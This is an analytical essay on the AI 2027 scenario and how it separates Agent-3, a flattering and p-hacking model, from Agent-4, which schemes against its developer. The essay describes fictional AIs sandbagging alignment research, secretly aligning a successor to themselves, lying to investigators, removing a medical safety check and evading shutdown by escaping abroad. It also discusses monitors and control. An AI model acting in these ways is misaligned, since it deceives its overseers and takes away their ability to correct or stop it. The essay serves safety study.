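# "Adversarially misaligned": how AI 2027 separates an AI with flawed goals from one working against its developers

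## What AI 2027 says about Agent-3 and Agent-4

*AI 2027* is a forecast, told as a month-by-month story, of how artificial intelligence might develop over the rest of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, wrote it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the material in a livelier style.

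AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to build advanced AI, a few months ahead of the fictional Chinese firm DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models, each of which helps to produce the next. AI 2027 calls Agent-3 "misaligned but not adversarially so" and its successor, Agent-4, "adversarially misaligned", and most of the plot after September 2027 depends on this difference.

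The web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it does not recommend the scenario it describes. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they reached was grim, and they then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

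In AI 2027, Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and Agent-4 in September 2027, and both dates are still predictions as of December 2026. In 2025, its authors already considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI of this kind, though their median guesses were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical forecasts was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly what Agent-4 is, will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. These forecasts are about capability, and a model could reach Agent-4's level of skill on schedule without sharing Agent-4's attitude toward its developers.

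### The Spec

Developers create a modern AI model by training a very large neural network on data. The model's behaviour comes from this process, which OpenAI, in a passage AI 2027 quotes, compares to training a dog. Developers don't write the model line by line, so a company that wants an honest model can't write honesty into its code.

Like real companies, OpenBrain writes a model specification, which AI 2027 calls the Spec. OpenAI uses the same name for its own version, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. OpenBrain's Spec for an early model combines a few vague goals, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. The company then uses other AI systems to help train the model until it has memorised the Spec and can reason about its maxims.

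A model can memorise a rule without being disposed to follow it. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore define misalignment as a failure to internalise the Spec "in the right way". They explain in a footnote that a model that has internalised the Spec in the right way robustly thinks as it requires, pursues all of the goals written there and no others, and obeys the rules in all circumstances. There are many wrong ways to internalise it, and they write that the classic one is to follow the Spec only insofar as doing so looks like a good strategy for achieving some other goal.

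AI 2027 repeatedly uses honesty as an example. Honesty might be one of a model's actual goals. Or the model might have learned honesty as a means to some other goal, and might drop it in a future situation where it no longer serves that goal. Or it might have learned to be honest only about the kinds of claims its evaluators can check. All of these models would give the same answers on a test made up entirely of checkable claims.

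This is a demanding standard. Very few people could claim to pursue all and only the goals in their employer's handbook, in all circumstances. A company also cannot directly verify that a model meets it. OpenBrain can train a model on the Spec, watch what it does, and report that, as far as anyone can judge, it seems to be following the Spec so far.

### The three labels

The labels come from a box titled "Alignment over time" (Appendix K in the PDF), where AI 2027 gives a guess at the state of each model, with reasons.

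Agent-2, the model of January 2027, is "mostly aligned". It has some sycophantic tendencies, telling people what they want to hear, and it sticks to OpenBrain's party line on any topic that has one. AI 2027 adds that large organisations built out of Agent-2 copies are not very effective. The entries for the next two models are largely about what such organisations do once they work.

AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as "misaligned but not adversarially so". Agent-3 is honest only about things that the training process can verify. Still, its copies collectively do "sort of try" to align Agent-4 to the Spec. They fail for much the same reasons OpenBrain's human staff did. Nobody involved can reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge are unwilling to give up enough performance for safety. A footnote adds two handicaps. Agent-3 has had a lot of training in making AI more capable but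 hardly any in alignment research, and it has absorbed the company's optimistic culture, where voicing worries counts as "doomerism".

AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as "adversarially misaligned". Its copies, taken together, understand that their goals differ from OpenBrain's and are willing to scheme against OpenBrain to achieve them. Those goals are a messy mix of drives to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down or otherwise losing power. The copies care almost nothing for human preferences, which AI 2027 compares to how little most people care about the preferences of insects.

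AI 2027 describes Agent-3 and Agent-4 as wanting things, which some readers will find hard to accept of software. It invites anyone who doubts that AI systems really understand things to read "behaves as if it understands" throughout. The entries for both models also refer to the collective, meaning all the running copies of one model treated as a single actor. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not care about being shut down, since that happens to them all the time during research, but the collective does seek to preserve itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend treating Agent-4's copies as one actor on the ground that they are far more alike than the members of any human organisation and far less divided into factions.

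The AI Futures Project's short summary of AI 2027 distinguishes Agent-4 from the earlier models more plainly. Both Agent-4 and the earlier models lied to people, but the earlier models did so without "systematically plotting to gain power" over them.

The main text of the September 2027 chapter describes Agent-4 as misaligned "like all its predecessors", but the box just below calls one of those predecessors, Agent-2, mostly aligned. The two statements are probably consistent if the main text uses "misaligned" in the strict sense of the footnote, where any wrong way of internalising the Spec counts, while the box describes a matter of degree. Agent-2's flattery would fail the strict test even if it did little damage. AI 2027 does not spell this out. On the strict reading, every Agent model in the story is misaligned, so calling one misaligned tells readers little unless they also know whether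 it is adversarial.

### How the two models behave

In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer. Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter its users and covers up evidence of failure. It makes dull experimental results look better by p-hacking, which means trying one statistical analysis after another until something looks significant. Before its honesty training, it sometimes makes up data. These incidents become less frequent as training goes on, but AI 2027 leaves open whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

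After months of testing, researchers find that Agent-3 does well where they can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones, such as on well-defined machine learning tasks. Elsewhere it tells people what they want to hear. When asked about politics, it gives the median position of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user believes something else, in which case it agrees with the user. When asked about the AI race, it gives a sober, reassuring answer that OpenBrain's staff find easy to accept.

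AI 2027 states that Agent-3 is not scheming against OpenBrain. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to the company, which is often different from what is good. It lacks the introspection to see how far it has drifted from the Spec, and it does not spend its time thinking about long-term goals but is "keeping its head down and doing its job". However, the scenario allows that Agent-3 is arguably already playing the training game, which means behaving in ways that score well with its trainers while knowingly disregarding what they want.

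AI 2027 states that Agent-3 is not plotting, but OpenBrain cannot tell this from its test results. The results are equally consistent with a model that has properly internalised the Spec, one that will behave differently once circumstances change, and one that is already plotting and waiting to act. Most people on the project assume the best because they have no specific evidence to the contrary.

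Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and after much more training a single copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants to make a profit and finds regulation annoying. He mostly complies, but he cuts some corners and fantasises about the day when someone removes the red tape. In this comparison, profit stands for success at tasks and progress in AI, and regulation stands for the Spec.

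Agent-4 mostly carries out its tasks as instructed, partly because extensive training has given it the impulse to work on any problem it is given, and partly because the humans would notice if it stopped being useful and would train the change away. It also doesn't try to escape from its datacenter, because if it keeps appearing aligned, OpenBrain will trust it with more and more, including the design of Agent-5. AI 2027 acknowledges that it could be wrong about this and lists reasons an adversarially misaligned model might try to escape, including that aligning a successor may turn out to be hard.

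Agent-4 works against its developers only in a few specific ways. It plans to align Agent-5 to itself while making Agent-5 look aligned to the Spec. To protect that plan, it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on the small fraction of alignment research that it thinks might solve the alignment problem or expose what it is doing. It also sandbags on research that would lead to its replacement. It does most alignment research properly because most of that research doesn't threaten it.

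Agent-3 and Agent-4 differ most clearly in how they treat their successors. OpenBrain relies on each of them to align the next model to the Spec. Agent-3 makes a half-competent attempt and fails, while Agent-4 is much better at the work but aligns its successor to something other than the Spec. A manager who saw only that the next model was misaligned could not tell whether its predecessor had tried and failed or had pursued a different target.

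Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, describes the same difference in terms of the goals each model ends up with. Agent-3 pursues a heavily distorted version of the Spec. Agent-4 pursues proxy goals, which correlated with reward during training but were not what the developer wanted, and instrumentally convergent goals such as knowledge and resources, which help with almost anything else. Kokotajlo also writes that both models pretend to be aligned to the Spec. This is slightly at odds with an Agent-3 that lacks the self-knowledge to see how far it has strayed, though the box does describe it as repeating the party line out of sycophancy. If Agent-3 also pretends, pretence cannot be what makes Agent-4 adversarial.

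### The vote and the two endings

OpenBrain's researchers find circumstantial signs that Agent-4 is working against them, someone leaks their memo to the press, and a joint committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings. In the race ending, it votes to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, Agent-5 wins the government's trust, and in mid-2030 an AI designed jointly by the American and Chinese systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess, investigators establish that Agent-4 has been lying about its research, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company then trains less capable models whose reasoning humans can read, and by January 2028 it has an aligned one. Humans keep control, but that control rests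 with a small committee. AI 2027 favors slowing down over racing but does not offer this ending as a plan.

### How sure the authors are

Kokotajlo and colleagues are not very confident in their account of what goes on inside the models. They introduce it as "best-guess speculation about LLM [large language model] psychology" and write that the literature has reached no consensus on what goals early systems of this kind would have. They settled on one specific hypothesis because a concrete story needs one. In a footnote to the comparison with insects, they call it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about human welfare to some extent. They are also unsure how much lying and sandbagging an adversarially misaligned model would need to do to capture its successor, and suggest that it might be less than the story depicts.

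Three of the five authors also disagree among themselves in the goals supplement, where they estimate how likely various kinds of goal are to feature prominently in a model like Agent-3. More than one kind can feature at once, so the figures need not add up to 100%. Kokotajlo gives 70% to an unintended version of the Spec or of the developers' intentions, while Lifland gives 50% and Larsen 40%. Larsen gives 80% to proxy and instrumentally convergent goals, and the other two give 50% each. In the story, those goals first become prominent in Agent-4, so Larsen, at least, thinks it likely that they would already be prominent one model earlier. The three did not estimate the chance that such a model would turn against its developer.

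## How to decide which label fits a model

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented Agent-3 and Agent-4, so they could state each model's goals, but anyone judging a real model has to work them out. AI 2027 defines the labels but gives no procedure for applying them, so the four questions below are inferred from its wording.

1. Do the model's aims differ from the Spec?
2. Does the model understand that they differ?
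3. Is it willing to scheme against the developer to achieve its own aims?
4. Do these answers describe one copy, or all the running copies acting together?

A model is adversarially misaligned only if the first three answers are all yes. If its aims differ but it doesn't know this, or knows but isn't willing to scheme, it is misaligned but not adversarially. The question about copies is included, though not as a further condition, because AI 2027 defines Agent-4's attitude as that of the collective, and a single copy may behave very differently.

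Almost any model will fail to match the Spec perfectly, so the label depends mainly on whether the model knows it is misaligned and whether it is willing to work against its developer. A model can meet one of these conditions without the other. Kokotajlo expects very capable AIs to "plausibly" scheme, depending on how strongly the Spec stressed honesty and how badly later training distorted it. On that account, a model could know that it wants something its developer doesn't and still be too honest to scheme, and it might even tell the developer.

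A model can meet the definition by being willing to act against its developers, even if it has not yet done so. Elsewhere in the same box, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-4 more strongly, as "deliberately trying" to subvert OpenBrain. Willingness is probably the better test for a developer to use, because a test that required trying would give the milder label to a model that would scheme but has not yet had a good opportunity.

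### Why lying is not enough

Agent-3 flatters users and hides its failures but isn't adversarial, so dishonesty alone doesn't make a model adversarial. It matters more whether the model lies to stop its overseers from correcting it. Agent-3 makes a disappointing experiment look better because impressive results score well. In the race ending, Agent-4 pretends that its research is too complicated for humans to understand, because a clear explanation might let them use its discoveries to align it.

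Agent-4 is easy to label as adversarially misaligned because it knows what the Spec requires, has other aims, and is willing to deceive OpenBrain to pursue them. AI 2027 compares it to an adult who grew up in a faith and no longer believes, with the Spec as the faith's rituals and commandments.

Agent-3 is harder to label because it lacks the introspection to see how far it has strayed, yet it is "arguably" playing the training game, which requires knowing that it is disregarding its trainers' wishes. AI 2027 loosely compares a model that plays the training game to a teenager who smiles and nods through a parent's lectures on politics and morality, and such a teenager usually knows that they disagree.

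The two descriptions can both be true if awareness comes in degrees. Agent-3 might know that its trainers wouldn't like its behavior on a particular task, yet have no view of its long-term goals or how far they are from the Spec. Kokotajlo describes something similar in people who have gradually reinterpreted their principles. They may not notice the change, and if someone else points out a conflict, they will explain it away in good faith. A model in this state could sincerely describe itself as honest.

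If Agent-3 does play the training game, though, it is at least partly aware, and only its unwillingness to scheme separates it from Agent-4. Even that difference is less clear than it looks, because scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing aims that the developer would not approve of, and hiding a failed experiment to get a better score arguably qualifies. A literal reading of the definition might therefore make Agent-3 adversarial, which is plainly not intended.

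The simplest fix is to count only deception meant to weaken the developer's ability to notice, correct or replace the model. That would include sabotaging research that might expose the model, but not fooling a grader on one task. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario with several leading American companies instead of one, supports this reading. It describes Agent-4 as having settled on long-term goals that conflict with those of its creators, and as knowing that it must work against them to succeed. AI 2027 describes nothing like this in Agent-3.

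On this reading, both models can "pretend to be aligned to the Spec", as Kokotajlo puts it, and still deserve different labels, because only Agent-4 pretends in order to keep OpenBrain from shutting it off.

### Harder cases

In the AI Futures Project scenario, Neuro-2, a model built by the rival company NeuroMorph, comes closer to being adversarially misaligned than Agent-3 does. A hospital network asks Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that Neuro-2 knew an overdose was possible and went ahead without warning the engineers.

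Neuro-2's aims differed from what its developer wanted, and it knew about the danger. According to a footnote, it was following the strategy that had earned the most reward in training, which was to optimise for speed. Nothing suggests that it kept quiet to protect itself or some longer plan, so it probably belongs with Agent-3. That classification would be less certain if it had kept quiet because it expected the engineers to stop the update, and the scenario does not give its reason. The label does not measure harm, since Neuro-2 kills four people without being adversarial and Agent-4 is adversarial well before it has hurt anyone.

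Single copies of Agent-4 are also hard to label because they don't mind being shut down. A tester who threatened one copy with shutdown and saw no resistance might conclude that the model accepts human control. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain isolates several earlier versions of Agent-4 and questions each about its research. They all lie, and they contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. So a copy that doesn't mind being shut down can still deceive people on behalf of the collective. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the collective to a company or a bureaucracy, which tries to preserve itself and grow because this helps it achieve its other goals. A tester would need to learn how a copy acts for the collective as well as for itself.

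The test leaves out whether a model's overseers would notice it plotting. Safer-1, the first of the slowdown ending's models with readable reasoning, is much less capable because of that design. It speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training environment is largely the same and still encourages deception and power-seeking. But the scenario describes it as "trapped", because its overseers would quickly notice any substantial plotting.

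Kokotajlo and colleagues call Safer-1 "misaligned but controlled" and don't say whether it would scheme if it could. "Controlled" describes what a model could get away with, not what it is willing to try, so Safer-1 may or may not be adversarially misaligned. At first the difference hardly matters, because OpenBrain can put Safer-1 to work, read its thoughts to learn how it is misaligned, and use what it learns to build an aligned successor, Safer-2. Whether a model is willing to scheme matters again with Safer-3, because humans can no longer follow its reasoning and rely on Safer-2 to read it. This oversight would fail if Safer-2 were willing to scheme.

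The test can also miss a dangerous model. AI 2027 raises the possibility that a few executives secretly alter the Spec so that the company's AIs are loyal to them. A model that fully internalised the altered Spec would pass as aligned because its aims would match the Spec, even though it would be deceiving the government, the public and most of the company. The four questions can detect a model that opposes its developer, but they rely on the developer having a single set of wishes.

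### How the label compares with other terms

Alignment researchers often use "scheming" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, either for the model itself or for other AIs. Unlike AI 2027's label, this definition specifies what the model wants from training. Agent-4 is both a schemer in this sense and adversarially misaligned, but a model whose aims drifted after training, and which only then began to deceive its developer, could be adversarially misaligned without ever having been a schemer. AI 2027's label also covers scheming for purposes other than power, though such cases may be rare because power helps with so many aims.

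Playing the training game is a broader idea that includes models that want a high score on the current task and don't care what happens afterwards. Such a model has little reason to protect its goals or capture its successor, but it isn't necessarily safe. It might deceive people or escape their control if that were the best way to get the score. It would then be working against its developer's oversight, and there would be very little difference between the two labels.

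"Deceptive alignment", a term from 2019, describes a model that has different goals from those its developer intended and behaves well in training so that training won't change its goals. It expects to act on them later, when doing so is safer. Many writers use the term more or less interchangeably with the narrow sense of scheming. But because the term specifies why the model behaves well, it excludes a model that schemes without aiming to protect its goals from training. It also usually refers to a single model, whereas AI 2027 is concerned with the collective goals of hundreds of thousands of copies.

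Policymakers may be more likely to encounter a graded scale, like the one in Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The scale starts with ordinary errors, such as a chatbot accidentally stating something false. In the middle is strategic or agentic misalignment, where a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or does harm because this advances an objective. At the far end are persistent malign objectives, which are lasting goals fundamentally incompatible with human safety or control. Musheno puts the worst known cases from current models in the middle.

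The scale includes milder cases than AI 2027's labels do. CSIS defines misalignment as behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, so a mistake counts even if the model's goals are fine. Agent-3 would fall in the middle and Agent-4 at the far end. But the middle includes both a model that cheats on a test and one that blackmails an executive to avoid being shut down, and a developer would want to treat those two very differently. The four questions can separate them, at least in principle.

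On the other hand, the scale explicitly addresses persistence, while AI 2027's short definition does not. Musheno distinguishes between a model that undermines human control as a lasting goal and one that does so only as a strategy in particular circumstances. Suppose that a model deceives its developer only when it faces replacement. AI 2027 doesn't settle whether this conditional willingness to scheme is enough to make the model adversarially misaligned. The question is easy to overlook because Agent-4 has long-term goals. A cautious developer should probably treat such a model as adversarial in the circumstances that trigger the deception, and find out how common those circumstances are.

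### What the verdict changes

OpenBrain's alignment plan has three steps: align a model, check that it is aligned, and use it to help align the next one. The last step is unreliable with a model like Agent-3, while a model like Agent-4 would use that step to work against the company.

In AI 2027, when evidence against Agent-4 emerges, the safety team wants to suspend it and bring back Agent-3. They would ask Agent-3 to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. Agent-3 is misaligned too, but the team wants it back because they can work around its faults. It makes mistakes where it can't tell good work from bad or where a flattering answer is rewarded, but it doesn't place them where a reviewer is least likely to look. Agent-3 is also useful as a monitor, and its copies go over all of Agent-4's code and find some of the first signs of sabotage.

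If a model is labeled "not adversarial", its work is worth checking but may still be unsound. In AI 2027, OpenBrain ends up with Agent-4 partly because it trusts Agent-3's research too much. When Agent-3 tests Agent-4, it doesn't think carefully about whether it is giving the humans an accurate picture.

Agent-4 is hard to check because it knows it is being checked and is better at the subject than the people checking it. In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains it and changes the Spec, which removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem. Government evaluators in AI 2027 conclude that an adversarially misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further alignment training. The developer would have to shut down its most capable model and train a new one by different methods. Doing so would set the company back in the race, which gives the people in charge a strong motive to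 prefer the milder label.

Retraining might not work on Agent-3 either. AI 2027 notes that once a model has learned to play the training game, more training may barely change its underlying goals. But Agent-3 isn't trying to pass those goals on, so the developer can keep using it while looking for a better method.

Calling a model adversarially misaligned does not always rule out using it. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans could hardly keep up with the research and the company thinks it can control Agent-4. The less worried researchers had argued earlier that Agent-4 could do little harm if it was closely monitored. That depends on how good the monitoring is, but using such a model for supervised work is at least a different decision from trusting it to choose its successor's goals.

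### Whether an adversarial model would resist

Agent-4 has reasons to stay in its datacenter. It has the chance to design Agent-5, and the humans would eventually notice an escape. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also give reasons why such a model might leave anyway. Aligning a successor is difficult. Getting caught might do the model little harm, since a company in a hurry might respond with rushed and ineffective fixes. And copies outside the datacenter could act faster and more aggressively, without needing human approval. Since a model can have reasons both to stay and to leave, the fact that it has never tried to escape is weak evidence about which label it deserves.

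In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and it does not resist. Kokotajlo, commenting on the 2026 scenario, calls this a flaw and writes that Agent-4 would probably find some way to fight back. The AI Futures Project scenario explores what might happen if it did. Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its disloyalty, but it sees leaving alone as a last resort because it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. So it lets China steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned.

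The American president later orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down because of a finding that it is more likely than not misaligned. By then the order can't remove it, because other copies survive abroad. More than a dozen governments start using those copies, and the crisis ends in a bargain between AIs that leaves humanity with a quarter of the resources of space. Agent-4 had made its contingency plans before OpenBrain's researchers circulated their first memo about it.

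## How training is supposed to turn flawed goals into opposition

OpenBrain builds a scheming model unintentionally. Kokotajlo and colleagues blame ordinary commercial training, which rewards finished tasks much more reliably than it rewards honesty. They describe the process stage by stage in the same appendix that contains the labels. The rule "be honest" comes up at every stage, so following it shows what they think goes wrong.

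### The training sequence

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. Predicting a passage well means imitating whoever wrote it, so the model develops what Kokotajlo and colleagues call an "author simulator", along with something that chooses which author to simulate. At this stage the model understands honesty roughly as well as people do but has no commitment to being honest, and it will write as an honest assistant or a swindler depending on the prompt. It also has little sense of what it is, and the scenario treats it as harmless.

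OpenBrain then trains the model to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. One common method is to show a model a description of such an assistant, collect its answers, and train it on those answers without the description, so that it behaves as if the description were always in its prompt. In AI 2027, this training succeeds in making honesty part of the model's fixed identity. Because that identity includes being a chatbot built by OpenBrain, the model also becomes aware of its own situation.

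The damage begins with agency training, a large amount of reinforcement learning on tasks where the model works alone for half an hour or more. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and strict honesty sometimes lowers the score, so training loosens the model's idea of honesty. The model stops counting convenient phrasing, or claims it isn't sure about, as dishonest. Training then changes how the model weighs honesty against being helpful and harmless. The model still has a rule to be honest, but it concludes that it may lie if a task requires it, a conclusion it would not have reached before agency training.

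Kokotajlo gives a similar example, in which the Spec requires Agent-3 to act in the best interests of humanity. Agent-3 occasionally thinks about what those interests are and decides that humanity would be better off with slower AI development. Complaining would achieve little, since OpenBrain's staff would probably treat the complaint as a bug and keep training. Thinking about the question also takes time away from tasks. So training favours a model that believes the company's plans are good for humanity. The company could leave such episodes out of the training data instead of penalising them, but Kokotajlo thinks this would still favour the same belief.

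Training also adds goals. Gathering resources helps with many tasks, and at first Agent-3 does it to be a more helpful assistant. But reasoning each time about why resources would help uses computing power and occasionally slows the model down, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. Gathering resources then becomes a goal in itself, which Agent-3 pursues whether or not it helps anyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the same could happen with acquiring information and flattering people.

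By the time OpenBrain puts Agent-3 to work, the model is honest only about what graders can check. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets far more training, most of it in huge teams of copies working on long, difficult projects. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade the results for both success and good behaviour. Agent-3 can't keep up, because it can't follow Agent-4's internal reasoning and Agent-4 knows exactly what looks good to Agent-3. That leaves Agent-4 to oversee itself, which quietly fails as its principles drift.

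Agent-4 ends up with drives to write code that works and to spot problems quickly, along with less explicit drives for knowledge and for power, meaning the ability to accomplish many different things, for instance by securing more chips. The collective of Agent-4 copies tries to preserve itself, though individual copies don't, partly because groups of copies that protect themselves and gain resources tend to outcompete those that don't. The collective goes through about a decade of experience in two months, so new ideas have plenty of time to spread among the copies and change.

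### What the model might want instead

AI 2027 had to choose one story, but Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* considers six hypotheses about what goals a model like Agent-3 would pursue. The table shows how likely he, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each think it is that a given kind of goal would feature prominently. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the model pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
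|---|---|---|---|
| The written Spec, even against its developers' intentions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Its developers' intentions, even against the Spec | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever would score well | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxy or instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
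| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The Spec and the developers' intentions can conflict because even a thousand-page document will have gaps and unintended consequences. A model might follow the intentions instead, but hundreds of employees have different intentions, and training refers to them much less directly than it refers to the Spec. The honesty example describes a model that learns an unintended version of its goals. Some rules last because they don't make the model less helpful, such as never threatening to kill a user, while others that do, such as refusing to help with unethical schemes, tend to weaken.

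Of the single goals an AI might develop, Larsen and Kokotajlo disagree most about reward. The argument for it is that a model that understands its situation will score best by trying to score well, so training should push it toward seeking reward. On the other hand, most people aren't obsessed with their own brain's reward system, even though it shapes them throughout their lives. Developers could also test for this goal fairly easily, by offering a large reward for something the Spec obviously forbids.

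To explain proxy goals, Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny network to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. It had learned to go to the corner first and then look for cheese.

The grading in this experiment was correct. The researchers rewarded the network for getting the cheese, and a written Spec would have set the same goal. But both goals earned the same reward in every training maze, so the result depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Kokotajlo considers predicting this more of an art than a science. The problem here differs from the one with honesty, where graders reward the wrong thing because they can't tell it from the right one. A company could fix its graders and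 still get a model that pursues the wrong goal in situations that training never covered.

"Something else" includes goals that a model picks up from science fiction about AI or reaches through moral philosophy. It also includes the optimistic possibility that an objective morality exists and that any sufficiently intelligent system will discover and follow it.

The last two rows describe models that combine goals. A model might weigh its goals against each other, as a person does who gives a tenth of their income to charity and spends the rest on their own life. Or it might have different goals in different circumstances, like someone who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning in a pond. Kokotajlo imagines an Agent-3 that pursues reward 95% of the time and follows the Spec in the 5% of cases where it is explicit and unambiguous. All three forecasters give this kind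 of arrangement a probability of at least 80%. Such a model could behave well on clear-cut tests and badly in most of its work without any plan to deceive anyone.

### From different goals to scheming

The table forecasts a model's goals, and none of its rows is "adversarial". A model could have almost any of these goals without being willing to scheme. For example, a model with a drive for knowledge might simply ask for a larger research budget.

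Scheming appears only in the last step of Kokotajlo's account, when huge numbers of AI copies are automating AI research. He thinks whether they scheme depends on how much the Spec stressed honesty and how much agency training distorted that emphasis.

Kokotajlo and colleagues make a good case for the early part of the sequence. If graders can't recognise dishonesty, they will sometimes reward it, and people and companies reinterpret their principles under similar pressure. The claim that means become ends is plausible but less well supported, since it depends on whether the extra reasoning is inefficient enough for training to remove it.

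The step from Agent-3 to Agent-4 is weaker. Agent-3 arguably plays the training game already, which should make its goals hard to change. Yet further training distorts Agent-4's original identity until it is "unrecognizable". Both could be true if Agent-3 plays the game only some of the time, or if Agent-4's new training methods are powerful enough to change those goals anyway. But if Agent-3's goals had settled, Agent-4 should have inherited Agent-3's distorted version of the Spec.

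AI 2027 also never explains how Agent-4 comes to know that it is misaligned. In the race ending, Agent-4 starts its work on Agent-5 with little idea of how AI goals work, and it can't tell which of its own preferences are its real goals. It may still know enough to see that OpenBrain wouldn't approve of them. But the scenario mostly assumes that Agent-4 would be willing to scheme, and doesn't really explain why it hides its goals instead of reporting them.

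*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues for this step more directly. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, expects companies to train models on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a business, because such models would be valuable. These tasks reward gathering resources and power, and they require a model to pursue consistent goals over a long time. Most models with long-term goals would try to preserve them by pretending to be aligned during training. Training would then reward or penalise only the pretence, so the models' real goals could drift anywhere.

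Hubinger's account gives a model a motive for deceiving its developers, which AI 2027's sequence largely lacks. In AI 2027, a model's goals drift a long way before it starts to scheme, while in Hubinger's account it can start to scheme early and drift afterwards. If Hubinger is right, developers might not get a long period with a model like Agent-3 in which to notice that something is wrong.

At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophe. He gave 10–15% to training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character the model can imitate, and 5–10% to pretraining producing a misaligned model by itself. He has since lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5%. In late 2025, he thought companies had not yet done enough long-term training to test his main worry.

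### Objections to the story

Some AI researchers think that alignment is more or less happening by default. In their view, models have become better at doing what developers want as companies have used more reinforcement learning. They think models learn about good and bad behaviour in pretraining, and that a modest amount of further training is enough to make them prefer the good. An aligned model can then help align the next one. This is also OpenBrain's plan in AI 2027, but these researchers expect it to work.

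Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he doesn't think this settles much, because humans can still check what these models do and the misaligned ones have been bad at hiding it. Neither will necessarily be true of models smarter than their overseers. The optimists' evidence counts against the early part of AI 2027's sequence, in which ordinary agency training already makes the models less honest. It is weaker evidence about Agent-4, which has had much more training and a grader that can't keep up with it.

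A related objection is that each model could be better aligned than the last. AI 2027 has a few large jumps between models, whereas real companies release models often, each only slightly different from the one before. Developers can study what went wrong and change the training. This is a good reason to doubt that drift will accumulate, and AI 2027's sequence includes little about how developers would respond to drift.

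But developers can correct only the problems they find. Cheating on tests is often easy to notice and annoys customers, so companies have good reason to fix it. A growing drive for resources may be harder to see and may even make a model more useful. Each new model could therefore look better aligned than the last while being worse in ways no test measures. The objection would hold if tests improved along with the models, but AI 2027 assumes they don't.

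Readers have also asked why Agent-4 loses all concern for people. Its training data contains a lot of literature and philosophy about why human lives matter, and no stage of the training sequence obviously removes that influence. One answer is that concern could survive without protecting anyone. A model might have a rule against killing that doesn't cover deaths that follow from deploying its successor. Or it might care about the total amount of good in the universe and decide that people are in the way. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in the footnote mentioned earlier that neither outcome is inevitable. Whether a model still cares about people might affect whether humanity survives the race ending, but it doesn't settle whether the model is adversarially misaligned, because a model could be fond of people and still scheme against the company that built it.

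In *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen argues that Agent-4 would have its own alignment problem, because it would have to build Agent-5, a more powerful AI that might not share its goals. Gatlen intuitively estimates a 7.4% chance that Agent-4 would align Agent-5 well enough in the month the scenario allows, and a 21.3% chance that it would believe it had. If it didn't believe this, it might delay its replacement by quietly doing worse work. Gatlen thinks the delay would more likely than not last at least three months.

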